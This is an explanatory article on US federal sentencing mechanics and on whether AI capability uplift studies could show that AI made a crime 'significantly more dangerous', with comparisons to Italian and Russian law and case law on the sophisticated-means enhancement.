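# Can capability uplift evaluations tell courts when AI made a crime more dangerous?

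## How a federal sentence is calculated and what an uplift study is

Capability uplift is the change in what people can do, or how well they can do it, when they have an artificial intelligence (AI) system instead of a stated alternative such as web search. Researchers measure it mostly for tasks that someone could use to cause harm, such as growing a virus or breaking into a computer network. In 2024 the US Department of Justice said it would seek longer sentences for offenses that AI had made "significantly more dangerous", and uplift studies seem like natural evidence for that claim. Whether a judge could rely on them depends partly on how federal sentences are calculated and on what the studies measure.

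### From offense level to prison term

The US Sentencing Commission, an independent agency in the judicial branch with seven voting members, writes the Sentencing Guidelines, the starting point for federal sentencing. *The Federal Sentencing Process*, a Congressional Research Service report, says that judges sentenced 61,678 people under the Guidelines in fiscal year 2024. The Guidelines center on a grid of 258 boxes, with 43 rows for offense levels, which rise with the seriousness of the crime, and six columns for criminal history categories. Each box gives a range of months in prison.

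The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) sets out the order of the calculation. The judge starts in Chapter Two with the guideline for the crime of conviction, which gives a base offense level. The judge then applies the guideline's specific offense characteristics, which are mostly increases for stated facts about the crime, such as the amount stolen. Chapter Three contains adjustments that can apply to almost any crime, based on the kind of victim, the defendant's role, obstruction of justice or use of a special skill. It also contains the reduction for accepting responsibility, which defendants usually do by pleading guilty. Under Chapter Four, the judge converts earlier convictions into points, which place the defendant in one of the six criminal history categories.

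An enhancement is a rule that raises the sentence when a stated fact is present. Unless the Commission has provided otherwise, enhancements add up, even when the same conduct triggers two of them. A robber who shoots a police officer can receive one increase for the injury and another because the victim was an officer. An enhancement for AI could be added in the same way to the existing one for "sophisticated means", the Guidelines' term for especially complex or intricate conduct in carrying out or hiding an offense.

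An invented defendant used a chatbot to write the messages for an investment fraud, took $400,000 from twelve people and pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud. The Sentencing Commission sets the base level for fraud at 7 when the crime carries a maximum sentence of 20 years or more, as wire fraud does, and at 6 otherwise. Under the loss table in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), in force since November 1, 2026, a loss above $350,000 adds 12 levels. Having ten or more victims adds 2, and an early guilty plea takes off 3. The defendant has one criminal history point, from an old, minor conviction, and so falls in criminal history category I. The parties still dispute whether the fraud involved sophisticated means.

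| Step | Ordinary fraud | With sophisticated means |
|---|---|---|
| Base offense level | 7 | 7 |
| Loss of $400,000 | +12 | +12 |
| Twelve victims | +2 | +2 |
| Sophisticated means | 0 | +2 |
| Acceptance of responsibility | −3 | −3 |
| Total offense level | 18 | 20 |
| Range in category I | 27–33 months | 33–41 months |

The ranges come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025), which the 2026 amendments did not change. Two levels add six months to the bottom of this defendant's range and eight to the top. To get the same two-level increase from the loss table, the defendant would have had to take more than $750,000. Two levels add more months in more serious cases. In category I, for example, going from level 30 to level 32 moves the range from 97–121 months to 121–151. The Commission also set a floor for this enhancement. If the result is still below level 12, the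 judge raises it to 12, so a very small fraud at level 7 goes up five levels instead of two.

Until 2005, judges had to sentence within the range in most cases. In *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court held that a binding system violated the right to a jury trial, because facts found only by the judge could raise the sentence above what the jury's verdict or the guilty plea allowed. The Court therefore made the Guidelines advisory. The judge must still calculate the range correctly and then weigh the factors that Congress listed in the sentencing statute, including the nature and circumstances of the offense, deterrence, and the need to avoid unwarranted disparities between similar defendants. Lawyers call a sentence outside the range on these grounds a variance. Older opinions also mention "departures", which relied on reasons for leaving the range that the Commission had written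 into the Guidelines. The Commission deleted those provisions in 2025, intending that judges could still use the same facts as grounds for a variance.

A variance can be large. Malachi Moon Seals pleaded guilty to threatening members of Congress and their families. His offense level of 20 in category I gave him a guideline range of 33 to 41 months, the same as the fraud defendant with sophisticated means. Judge Tymkovich (2026) recounts in *United States of America v. Malachi Mathias Moon Seals* that the prosecution, the probation office and the defense all asked for probation, and that the trial judge agreed "with severe hesitation". The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range Over Time* reports that nationally, 51.5 percent of sentences in fiscal 2025 fell within the range and 31.2 percent were variances. In fiscal 2022, 41.9 percent fell within the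 range.

Evidence about AI could therefore affect a sentence in two ways. A prosecutor could use it to prove a fact that raises the offense level, but only if a guideline adds levels for that fact. The prosecutor could also offer it as a reason for a variance, which a judge who finds it persuasive could grant without a new rule.

### How the Guidelines change

The Commission can create an enhancement without waiting for Congress to pass a law. It publishes a proposal, takes written comments and may hold a public hearing. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), the Commission generally sends its amendments to Congress by May 1, and unless Congress acts against them, they take effect on the date the Commission has chosen, usually November 1 of the same year. For the amendments now in force, the Commission published proposals in December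 2025 and took comments until February 10, 2026 (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2025), then sent the package to Congress on April 30. Congress has also at times directed the Commission to write or amend a particular guideline, and *Introduction to Federal Sentencing* notes that it has even drafted guideline text itself.

Congress requires the Commission to write Guidelines that reflect, as far as practicable, "advancement in knowledge of human behavior" as it bears on criminal justice. A body of uplift studies could therefore support a general rule even if no single study could settle a case. In 2026 the Commission reviewed all 298 specific offense characteristics in Chapter Two and deleted 26 that no judge had applied in five fiscal years, so a very narrowly worded AI enhancement might not last. A new enhancement also would not apply to crimes committed before it took effect, because the Supreme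 Court held in *Peugh v. United States* (2013) that judges may not sentence under Guidelines harsher than those in force when the defendant committed the crime.

A fraud enhancement usually adds two levels, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission also changes offense levels by that amount for routine reasons. Its 2026 loss table mainly corrects for inflation, and in its *Public Data Briefing Video Transcript* (2026), the Commission estimated that the correction would take two levels off for 37 percent of people sentenced under the fraud guideline.

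### Four kinds of evidence about AI and harm

Suppose the prosecutor in the fraud case argues that the chatbot made the scheme more dangerous. The evidence might be a capability evaluation, a red-teaming exercise, a report of real misuse or an uplift trial. People often cite these as if they were interchangeable.

A capability evaluation tests a model by itself. The tester gives it a fixed set of questions, or a practice network to break into, and scores the results. A high score shows that the model can produce the answer or carry out the attack, but not that a given kind of user could get and use that help, or would need it.

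In expert red-teaming, specialists act as a determined misuser might, looking for ways around the model's refusals and judging how useful its answers would be. They can show what a skilled, patient person can get from the model, including things that no question set covered. Because there is no comparison group, they cannot measure how much an ordinary offender gains.

AI developers, police forces and security companies publish reports of real misuse. Unlike laboratory exercises, these reports can establish that actual offenders used AI and what they used it for. They cannot show how well the same offenders would have done without AI, and they leave out anyone whose misuse went undetected.

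In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work on a task with or without AI, then compare how the groups perform. The results can show the average effect of AI access for the people, tasks and model in the trial, but not its effect on a particular person, especially someone who wasn't in the trial.

The word "uplift" can mislead a court because leading organizations define it differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 guidelines for such trials, documents the differences. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tied the term to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI has rarely used the term, and when it has, it meant the improvement of one model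 version over another, with no human in the comparison. An expert witness who testified to "substantial uplift" in OpenAI's sense would be reporting a capability evaluation, but the judge couldn't tell that from the word alone.

### How to read a trial

Random assignment means that chance decides who gets the AI. If participants chose for themselves, the more capable or more motivated ones might pick the AI, and their success would look like an effect of the AI. Random assignment tends to spread skill and motivation evenly across the groups, more reliably when the groups are larger, so AI access is the only systematic difference between them.

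The people who work without the AI form the control arm, and the resources they are allowed to use are the baseline. If they can search the web, the study measures how much the AI helps beyond web search. If they have no resources at all, the result mixes the AI's help with help that ordinary reference material could have provided. If some members of the control arm secretly use a chatbot, the two groups become more alike and the measured effect usually shrinks.

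In a hypothetical study, 30 of 100 people with AI finish a task, compared with 20 of 100 with only web search. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, here 30 percent over 20 percent, or 1.5. Some researchers instead report an odds ratio, which divides the odds of success with AI (30 to 70) by the odds without it (20 to 80), giving about 1.7. Both figures describe the same result, but reading the odds ratio as "70 percent more likely to succeed" would overstate it. Neither figure shows how common success was. A rise from 2 percent to 3 percent also has a risk ratio of 1.5, but it means one extra success per hundred people instead of ten.

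A different sample of participants would have produced somewhat different counts. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated trials. For the invented trial, the interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 2.5. A risk ratio of 1 means no effect, so the results are compatible with AI slightly hindering participants, having no effect, or more than doubling their success rate. They do not prove that AI did not help. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 1.3 to 1.8 and would no longer include 1.

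Researchers conventionally claim an effect only when chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed in fewer than one in 20 trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter threshold of one in 200 for new causal claims. The smaller invented trial would meet neither threshold.

### Why anyone runs these studies

AI developers and governments pay for uplift studies to help them make decisions about models. Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know whether it would help people with a dangerous task enough to justify holding it back or adding stronger safeguards, such as filters that block certain answers. Governments want the same information when they set safety thresholds and write policy.

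That purpose shapes the design of these studies. Testers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards to learn what the model can do without them, whereas a defendant will usually have used the public version with its refusals in place. The studies report averages because a developer about to give millions of people access doesn't need to know which of them would have succeeded anyway. The developer can also reasonably act on weak evidence. If the interval runs from 0.9 to 2.5 and the harm is an epidemic, the upper end is reason enough to add a filter, even though it will wrongly block some questions. A judge who lengthened a sentence based on the same interval would be making a finding about what one person had already done, and a mistake would mean extra months in prison.

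## What "significantly more dangerous" could mean

The phrase "significantly more dangerous" comes from a speech, and the speaker did not define it. To apply it, a judge would have to decide what danger is, what to compare the defendant's crime with, and how large a difference is enough. The Justice Department later avoided these questions by asking the Sentencing Commission for a rule that did not depend on danger.

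### The speech and the request

On February 14, 2024, Lisa Monaco, then the second-ranking official at the US Department of Justice, spoke about AI at the University of Oxford. In *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*, she argued that existing criminal law covered AI, since "price fixing using AI is still price fixing". American law has long punished crimes more heavily when the offender used a gun, because guns make crimes more dangerous, and she thought AI could also make crimes more dangerous. She promised that prosecutors would seek longer sentences, where the law allowed, for "offenses made significantly more dangerous by the misuse of AI". If the existing sentencing enhancements proved inadequate, the Department would ask for changes.

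Monaco repeated the warning to white-collar lawyers in San Francisco on March 7. It covered companies and people who deliberately misused AI for price fixing, fraud or market manipulation (Carrier Management, 2024). VonCannon (2024), a former federal prosecutor, noted in *How Harsher Penalties For AI Crimes May Work In Practice* that no sentencing guideline mentioned AI by name. She expected the Department to rely on the enhancements for sophisticated means and special skill. She could not tell how weak the link between the AI and the crime would have to be before a prosecutor decided not to seek a harsher sentence.

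On July 15, in the Criminal Division's annual letter to the Sentencing Commission, the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) formally asked the Commission to consider a Chapter Three enhancement for defendants who used AI to commit an offense, prepare for it or try to avoid arrest. The enhancement could apply to almost any crime. The Division gave three reasons for concern: AI can make crimes easier to commit, increase the harm they do, and help offenders delay or avoid detection. It did not suggest how many offense levels the enhancement should add.

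The word "significantly" appears in the letter only where the Division recounts Monaco's speech. Under the rule the Division requested, a prosecutor would not have to show that AI made the crime any more dangerous. The rule also covers any use of AI, not only "misuse." A bank robber who asked a chatbot when the branch opened would qualify, because he used AI in preparation. The Division presented this breadth as an advantage. The new enhancement would reach all offenses and simple uses of AI, unlike the sophisticated-means enhancement for fraud, and it would apply whether or not using the AI took any skill, unlike the special-skill enhancement. The Division acknowledged that AI's impact needed further study, but it wanted to send offenders "a valuable early signal."

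Monaco's comparison with guns fits the broad rule better than it fits her phrase "significantly more dangerous." Under the drug-trafficking guideline, a gun adds two levels if it was present, unless it clearly had nothing to do with the offense. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the gun made the particular deal more dangerous, because the Commission has already decided that guns generally do. Whether AI should be treated the same way depends on whether it adds danger as reliably as a gun does.

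Elsewhere in the same letter, the Division objected to treating all guns alike. It wanted longer sentences for felons who fit a pistol with a device that turns it into a machine gun, because the device lets one pull of the trigger empty the magazine and makes the gun harder to control. This argument is about how much danger the device adds to a weapon the offender already has. The Division did not similarly distinguish an AI system that designs an attack from one that corrects the spelling in a threat.

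### What became of the request

The U.S. Sentencing Commission has not adopted an AI enhancement. In its *Federal Register Notice of Final 2025-2026 Priorities* (2025), the Commission planned to consider a Chapter Three adjustment for sophistication in preparing an offense, committing it or evading detection. Those stages closely match the ones in the Department's request, but the adjustment would have depended on sophistication, and the Commission did not mention AI.

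The draft that followed in December 2025 treated the unusual use of "advanced or emerging technologies" as one sign of sophistication. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-enterprise group, guessed in its *Proposed Amendments to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) that the wording was about AI. It asked the Commission to say so and "explain why AI makes the difference". Otherwise, it warned, a future fraudster could get a longer sentence for driving a newly fuel-efficient car. The objection applies to any sentencing enhancement based on technology, because novelty alone does not harm a victim.

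The Commission left sophisticated means out of the amendments it sent to Congress in April 2026. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026) lists its current priorities, adopted in August. They include a broad evaluation of the Guidelines for their 40th anniversary, but not AI or sophisticated means. The Commission could still take up AI under its usual heading for miscellaneous issues. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice of Proposed 2025-2026 Amendments Published December 2025* (2025), at least three members must vote to publish a proposal and at least four to send it to Congress. On the normal schedule, an AI enhancement could take effect in November 2027 at the earliest.

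The Department has moved Monaco's speech to its web archive, under a notice that the information may be outdated. Archiving a speech does not withdraw a policy, and prosecutors can argue for a variance based on a defendant's use of AI without a special policy. But the speech does not show what the Department now means by "significantly more dangerous."

### Use, complexity and effect

A rule that lengthens sentences for AI crime can require the prosecutor to prove any of three facts. A use test requires proof that the defendant used AI. A complexity test, such as the one for sophisticated means, requires proof that the conduct was especially intricate. An effect test requires proof that AI made the crime more dangerous. Four invented defendants show how far the results can differ.

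| Defendant | Used AI | Complex conduct | AI made it more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a chatbot correct the spelling in a scam letter that would have worked anyway | Yes | No | No |
| Types one request and gets thousands of scam messages to send | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
| Spends weeks building a fake video call that fools nobody a phone call would not have fooled | Yes | Yes | No |
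| Hides stolen money behind a chain of shell companies, without AI | No | Yes | No |

Uplift studies are most relevant to the last column. A chat log can prove that the defendant used AI, and an account of what the defendant did can prove complexity. If studies showed that AI adds danger in most of the cases a use test would cover, they could still help the Commission decide whether to adopt one. After that, they would have little to do with any individual finding.

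American lawmakers have mostly proposed use tests. In November 2025, Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025), which would set special penalties for mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering committed "with the assistance of artificial intelligence". The bill uses the definition of AI in a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. That definition arguably covers an email program that suggests the next word.

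The bill would raise fines for AI-assisted crimes but leave maximum prison terms unchanged, at 20 years for wire fraud and 30 for bank fraud. Fines for AI-assisted money laundering could reach three times the sum laundered. As of August 3, 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed the bill as introduced but no further along. The same was true of the QUIET Act, which would raise penalties for some robocall violations that involve AI impersonation. Congress did pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, but that law makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, rather than lengthening sentences for existing crimes when the offender uses AI.

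A Kentucky legislator wants to prevent defendants from avoiding responsibility by blaming AI (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). Such a law would affect whether a defendant is guilty, but it would leave open whether AI made the crime more dangerous.

Russia may go further than the American bills. Its Investigative Committee has drafted a bill that would make the use of information technology or AI an aggravating circumstance in the Criminal Code, according to Life.ru's *СК предложил ужесточить наказание за преступления с применением ИИ* (2026). In Life.ru's *Нейросеть подпишет приговор* (2026), Alexander Tolmachev, a member of parliament, said that nobody would be punished merely for using AI. If he meant only that there must also be a crime, such as blackmail or fraud, the draft would still apply a use test to people who commit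 one.

### Italy's effect test

Italy has enacted a rule that comes closer to Monaco's phrase. Law No. 132 of September 23, 2025, in force since October 10 of that year, added an aggravating circumstance to article 61 of the Criminal Code, which applies to crimes in general. Vaccari (2025), in *Gli attuali profili penalistici dell'intelligenza artificiale alla luce della legge n. 132/2025*, gives the Italian text. In English, it covers committing a crime by means of AI systems when:

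- the systems, by their nature or because of how the offender used them, were an insidious means;
- their use in any event hindered public or private defense; or
- their use made the consequences of the crime worse.

"Public or private defense" means the authorities' or the victim's ability to guard against the crime. Under Italian law, a general aggravating circumstance of this kind can raise a sentence by up to a third.

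Using AI is therefore not enough by itself. The condition about consequences corresponds to the US Department's concern about greater harm, and the one about defense overlaps with its concern about detection. The Italian list does not separately include making a crime easier. If a chatbot only saved a fraudster time writing messages, the prosecutor would still have to show that the messages were insidious, weakened someone's defenses or led to worse consequences. But the Italian text has no equivalent of "significantly", so a small worsening might be enough.

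A court could hold that AI systems are insidious "by their nature." Every crime committed with one would then qualify, and the test would be whether AI was used rather than what effect it had. Negri, in *New anti-deep fake law*, expects judges to decide case by case, with the help of experts if necessary, whether the AI helped catch the victim off guard. A study of how often AI-generated messages deceive people would be relevant to that decision.

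Vaccari doubts that Italy needed the new aggravating circumstance. The Criminal Code already had one for exploiting conditions that hinder defense and another, which courts have seldom applied, for making the consequences of a crime worse. He calls the addition partly "redundant" and expects the overlap to cause uncertainty. He thinks the legislature added it to stress that AI is dangerous. Writing in December 2025, he cited no rulings on the new text and left it to the courts to show its practical value.

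The same law contains use tests for particular crimes, under which the prosecutor does not have to prove that the AI made anything worse. An offender who obstructs someone's political rights by violence, threats or deception normally faces one to five years in prison, but faces two to six for doing it with AI. Market manipulation normally carries one to six years, but two to seven if the offender used AI. The maximum fine for market manipulation is normally €5 million, and *Italy enacts comprehensive AI law that establishes human authorship requirement* (Apa and Marchisotti, 2025) reports that it rises to €6 million when AI is used.

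Negri also reports an opinion from the CSM, the governing council of Italy's judiciary, that AI is already common in financial crime. Offenders use automated social media accounts, for example, to talk up a stock before selling it. If nearly all market manipulators use AI, a use test raises the penalty for nearly all of them and no longer singles out the worst cases.

### Danger as expected harm

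A judge who applied an effect test would need a definition of danger. A workable one is expected harm, meaning the chance that an offense succeeds, times the harm if it does, summed over all attempts and victims. When the attempts are much alike, it can be calculated as follows:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

AI made an offense more dangerous if this figure was higher than it would have been without AI. The definition covers likely harm as well as actual harm, so it also applies to a planned attack that the police stopped. It covers all three of the Department's concerns, but some better than others.

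Making a crime easier can raise either of the first two quantities. AI may improve the chance that an attempt works, or it may save enough labor that the offender makes more attempts. Monaco mentioned both "wanna-be hackers" and the most sophisticated cybercriminals, and the two groups need different comparisons. Without AI, an expert might still have carried out a smaller version of the attack, whereas a beginner might not have been able to attempt it. A beginner's success rate without AI could be close to zero, which would make the ratio of the success rates with and without AI enormous even if the attack remains unlikely to work.

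The third quantity is how much harm the crime does. A more convincing fake of an executive's voice, for instance, might persuade an employee to transfer $500,000 instead of $50,000.

Detection is harder to include in expected harm because only some of its effects belong there. A fraud that runs for six months before anyone notices will involve more attempts than one that runs for two, and the victims will probably recover less of their money. Both effects count. Evading detection also weakens deterrence, because other people see that offenders get away with it. Economists of crime often argue that if the chance of punishment falls by half, the penalty must double to deter as well as before. A judge may weigh deterrence in choosing a sentence, but the crimes of people who were not deterred are not part of this defendant's expected harm. An experiment that measures how well people complete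 a task would not capture the loss of deterrence either.

Whether a study finds any uplift can depend on what it counts as an attempt. Suppose a fraudster can write 200 messages by hand in a month, and 2 percent of them succeed. With a chatbot he sends 4,000 in the same time, and 2 percent still succeed. His successes rise from 4 to 80 a month, but a study that counts each message as an attempt would find no uplift.

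| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 200 | 4,000 |
| Success rate per message | 2% | 2% |
| Expected victims | 4 | 80 |
| Loss per victim | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Expected total loss | $12,000 | $240,000 |

If researchers showed each person one message, they would find a risk ratio of 1, or no uplift. If they gave would-be fraudsters a month and counted their victims, they would find that AI multiplied the harm by 20. Both results would be correct, but an expert who cited only the first could mislead the court by accurately saying that AI had made no difference to whether the messages worked.

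The choice of handwritten messages as the comparison matters just as much. Mail-merge software could send 4,000 copies of a letter, each with a different name, long before chatbots existed. If the fraudster would otherwise have used mail merge, and its letters would also have fooled 2 percent of recipients, AI added nothing. His email records may show how many messages he sent, but they won't show how many he would have sent without AI.

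A court could also compare the offense with a typical crime of the same kind, which can give the opposite answer. If most fraudsters now use chatbots, a chatbot-assisted fraud may be no more dangerous than the typical fraud, even though both would have been smaller without AI. Monaco spoke of offenses "made" more dangerous by AI, which fits comparing the defendant's crime with the same crime committed without AI.

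### How much is "significantly"?

Researchers call a result significant if chance alone would rarely produce it. The word describes the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. Suppose a trial with 20,000 people in each group finds that 21 percent succeed with AI and 20 percent without it. The difference is statistically significant by the usual standard, but AI has raised the success rate by only a twentieth. The rise from 20 to 30 percent in the earlier invented trial was not significant, although the estimated effect was ten times as large. If an expert testified that AI "significantly" improved success, the expert might mean that the result was statistically significant, while the judge might think the effect was large.

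Monaco presumably meant a difference large enough to matter, which could be a large ratio or a large amount of added harm. AI can produce one without the other. If it triples an incompetent poisoner's chance of killing a thousand people, from one in a million to three in a million, the ratio is 3 but the expected number of deaths rises by only 0.002. If it makes a $50 million fraud 2 percent more profitable, the ratio is only 1.02 but the victims lose another $1 million. A rule based only on ratios would penalize incompetent amateurs most, because they had the most room to improve, while a rule based only on added harm would treat small improvements as grave whenever the underlying crime was large.

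The fraud guideline suggests one possible threshold. Under the loss table that the U.S. Sentencing Commission adopted in 2026, the first increase applies to losses above $9,000, and 14 further steps each add two more levels. For 11 of those 14 steps, the loss must grow two- to threefold. If a two-level increase for AI should reflect about as much added harm as a two-level increase for loss, then AI should have at least doubled the expected harm. A risk ratio of 1.5 would fall short unless AI had also increased the number of attempts or the harm per success. The Commission has never endorsed this conversion, but using it would keep an AI enhancement in proportion to the rest of the fraud guideline.

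The Commission recently used "significantly" in one of its own rules. Since November 2026, judges have treated chemical relatives of fentanyl, an opioid, as harshly as the more familiar fentanyl analogues unless the defendant proves an exception. One exception is for a substance "significantly less potent than fentanyl". The Commission gave no percentage there either, but its rule, unlike Monaco's phrase, specifies which property to measure, which substance to compare against, and which side must prove the difference.

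"Significantly" might also refer to blame. One fraudster asks a chatbot to pick out people who have recently lost a husband or wife. Another writes his own letters, and his email program improves them without his asking. Even if the AI added the same expected harm in both cases, most people would think the first fraudster deserved more punishment for using it. Monaco's word "misuse" allows for that judgment. The U.S. Sentencing Commission also treated an offender's culpability and the harm to the victim as separate matters when it set out to review the fraud guideline. Uplift studies can help courts estimate the harm AI added, but courts have to determine what the defendant knew and intended from the facts of the case.

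### Harm the Guidelines already count

Even when AI clearly made a crime more dangerous, the sentence may already reflect the added danger. Suppose the fraudster with the 4,000 messages is caught, pleads guilty to wire fraud and has the same minor record as the defendant in the earlier example. Suppose also that none of his victims suffers serious financial hardship and that 200 handwritten messages would be too few to count as mass-marketing. Either serious hardship or mass-marketing could add levels.

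| Step | By hand | With AI | With AI and a two-level AI enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base offense level | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Loss ($12,000 or $240,000) | +2 | +10 | +10 |
| Ten or more victims | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| AI enhancement | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Guilty plea | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| Total offense level | 7 | 16 | 18 |
| Range in category I | 0–6 months | 21–27 months | 27–33 months |

In this case, AI only increased the number of messages. The extra messages led to more victims and a larger loss, which already raised the bottom of the range from zero to 21 months. An AI enhancement would add six more months for the same fact, which lawyers call double counting. A judge would probably have to apply the enhancement anyway, unless the Commission wrote an exception. The defendant could still argue for a variance on the ground that the range punished him twice for the size of his fraud.

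The problem is larger in a real fraud that VonCannon analyzes. Scammers used deepfakes of a company's chief financial officer and other staff in a video call, and employees in Hong Kong sent them more than $25 million. Under the loss table then in force, VonCannon put the ringleader's sentencing range at 78 to 97 months before any enhancement for the technology. The enhancement for sophisticated means raised the range to 97 to 121 months, and the one for special skill raised it to 121 to 151. VonCannon attributes only these two increases to AI, but also observes that the employees might never have sent the money without the deepfakes. If so, much of the original 78 months was already punishment for a loss that AI made possible. The new loss table would reduce the increase for a loss of that size from 22 levels to 20, but the loss increase and the two enhancements would still overlap.

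Existing sentencing rules do miss some added danger. For fraud, judges use the actual loss or the loss the defendant intended, whichever is greater, and intended loss includes money that the defendant had little chance of getting. If someone tries to steal $1 million from a company by imitating its director's voice and fails, the guideline calculation uses $1 million, however likely the attempt was to succeed. If AI raised the chance of success from 5 percent to 50 percent, the expected loss rose from $50,000 to $500,000, but the calculation stays the same. An AI enhancement would account for that increase, and an experiment that measured how often voice imitations succeed would help to show how large it was.

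The same is true of a failed attempt to make a weapon, where there may be no injury or financial loss to count under the Guidelines. An enhancement limited to danger not covered by other provisions would apply to cases like these, but not to the man with the 4,000 messages, because the loss and the number of victims already reflect all of AI's contribution to his crime.

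## How courts apply the enhancements for sophisticated means and special skill

Even without a new rule for AI, prosecutors can seek the enhancements for sophisticated means and special skill, each of which adds two offense levels. Judges have long applied both to people who committed crimes with computers, but neither rule requires them to decide whether the computer made the crime more dangerous.

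### The fraud enhancement

The fraud guideline, section 2B1.1, adds two offense levels if the defendant moved a scheme to another jurisdiction to evade the authorities, ran a substantial part of it from abroad, or committed an offense that "otherwise involved sophisticated means". The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2025), a notice of proposed changes, reproduces the official commentary, which says sophisticated means requires "especially complex or especially intricate offense conduct". A telemarketing fraud ordinarily qualifies if the main office is in one jurisdiction and the callers are in another. Hiding money behind fictitious entities, shell companies or offshore accounts ordinarily qualifies too.

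These are all ways of organizing a fraud, and a criminal could use any of them with paper and a telephone. The commentary does not mention software or any other technology.

Three tax guidelines contain much the same enhancement. The money-laundering guideline has a version that is slightly easier to meet, because the conduct must be "complex or intricate" but does not have to be especially so.

Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2005 Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2005), the sophisticated means enhancement applied if the fraud involved such means, whoever was responsible for them. A minor participant could receive the enhancement because of an accomplice's elaborate bookkeeping. In 2015 the Commission added the condition that the defendant must have "intentionally engaged in or caused" the sophisticated conduct.

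Someone who pays an accountant to set up a chain of shell companies has caused the sophisticated conduct, and a prosecutor could argue the same of someone who has a chatbot plan the chain. But the defendant must also have caused it intentionally. If the chatbot added a layer of concealment that the defendant neither requested nor understood, the defense can argue that the defendant didn't intend it.

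The increase is fairly common. Citizen Portal, summarizing a Commission presentation, reports that in fiscal 2024 judges applied this part of the fraud guideline to 977 people, 20 percent of those they sentenced under it. About 74 percent of the 977, or roughly 720 people, qualified through the clause on sophisticated means. They made up about one in seven of everyone sentenced under the guideline.

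### Comparing a scheme with an ordinary fraud

Almost every fraud takes some planning and some lying, so calling a scheme "especially complex" requires a comparison. Federal appeals courts have mostly compared the defendant's scheme with an ordinary crime of the same type. In *United States v. Hance* (2007), the Eighth Circuit looked for conduct notably more intricate than a "garden-variety" offense. In *United States v. Adepoju* (2014), the Fourth Circuit rejected the enhancement for a bank fraud that relied on stolen identities and forgery, because bank fraud usually involves such methods.

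A recent reversal shows that a fraud can involve a lot of deception and still count as ordinary. George Guldi, a disbarred real estate lawyer, was in a New York prison in 2017 when a mortgage company wrote to him about a payment of $253,236. The company had mistaken a bank's settlement check for a payment on his mortgage. Guldi knew he had paid nothing, and he offered a former girlfriend, Victoria Davidson, a share of the money if she could get it. She telephoned the company, claimed to be a lawyer, said that she and Guldi had sent the money by mistake, and forged a letter of authority from him. The company wired the full amount to her personal account. Guldi then advised her to turn it into bank checks and to keep cash withdrawals small enough to avoid extra reporting.

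The trial judge in *United States v. Guldi* added two levels for sophisticated means and sentenced Guldi to 36 months. In 2025, the Second Circuit held that his conduct did not warrant the increase and ordered a new sentencing because it could not say that the error was harmless. Guldi did not know about the forged letter when Davidson sent it, so even if the forgery had been sophisticated, the 2015 condition would have required prosecutors to show that he intentionally caused it.

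The Eleventh Circuit, by contrast, upheld the enhancement in *United States v. Ghertler* (2010). Ghertler telephoned companies, posed as one of their senior executives and talked employees into sending money. The court found the scheme sophisticated as a whole and did not require each step to be. Like Davidson, Ghertler relied on a telephone and a false story. But he researched his targets beforehand and deceived several companies, whereas Guldi and Davidson exploited one company's mistake.

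Ghertler did by voice alone what the scammers in the Hong Kong deepfake case did with faked video. A prosecutor in a similar deepfake case would have a good argument for the sophisticated means enhancement without mentioning AI, because research, impersonation and repetition were enough in Ghertler's case in 2010. Evidence that the deepfakes made the employees more likely to pay would be irrelevant to that argument.

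Benesch, a law firm, says that courts have applied the sophisticated means enhancement inconsistently and disagree about what counts as "especially complex". Some inconsistency is hard to avoid, because judges compare each case with an ordinary fraud but have no description of one.

The evidence in these disputes is about what the defendant did. The Second Circuit reconstructed the Guldi scheme from recorded prison calls, the forged letter and Davidson's bank records. Hall Approved describes a 2024 Tenth Circuit case in which a man named Sutton diverted $485,598 of a small business's payments to his own accounts over about seven years, some of it after the business had fired him. The probation office, which writes a report for the judge before sentencing, classed his methods as sophisticated. Payment records could prove the length of the scheme and the number of transfers. In Hance, Adepoju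 and Ghertler, the judges based their idea of an ordinary fraud on earlier cases and general experience, not on statistics or expert testimony.

### The December 2025 proposal

In December 2025 the U.S. Sentencing Commission proposed to rewrite the definition of sophisticated means to try to address two requests. Members of the public wanted a narrower rule, complaining that judges were applying the enhancement to people who used "commonplace technologies". The Justice Department wanted a broader one and had asked the Commission to consider merging the enhancements in the fraud, tax and money-laundering guidelines into a single adjustment in Chapter Three.

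The proposal would define sophisticated means as carrying out or hiding an offense in a way that is more complex than is typical for that kind of offense. Using advanced or emerging technologies would be one way to reach that level. The Commission bracketed two options for comment on when the technology would count. The offender would have to use it either "in ways not routinely employed by everyday users" or in a way that was "more specialized, elaborate, or unusual" than an ordinary person's use of it. The Commission added that offenders often use sophisticated means to increase the scale of a crime or to make it especially hard to detect.

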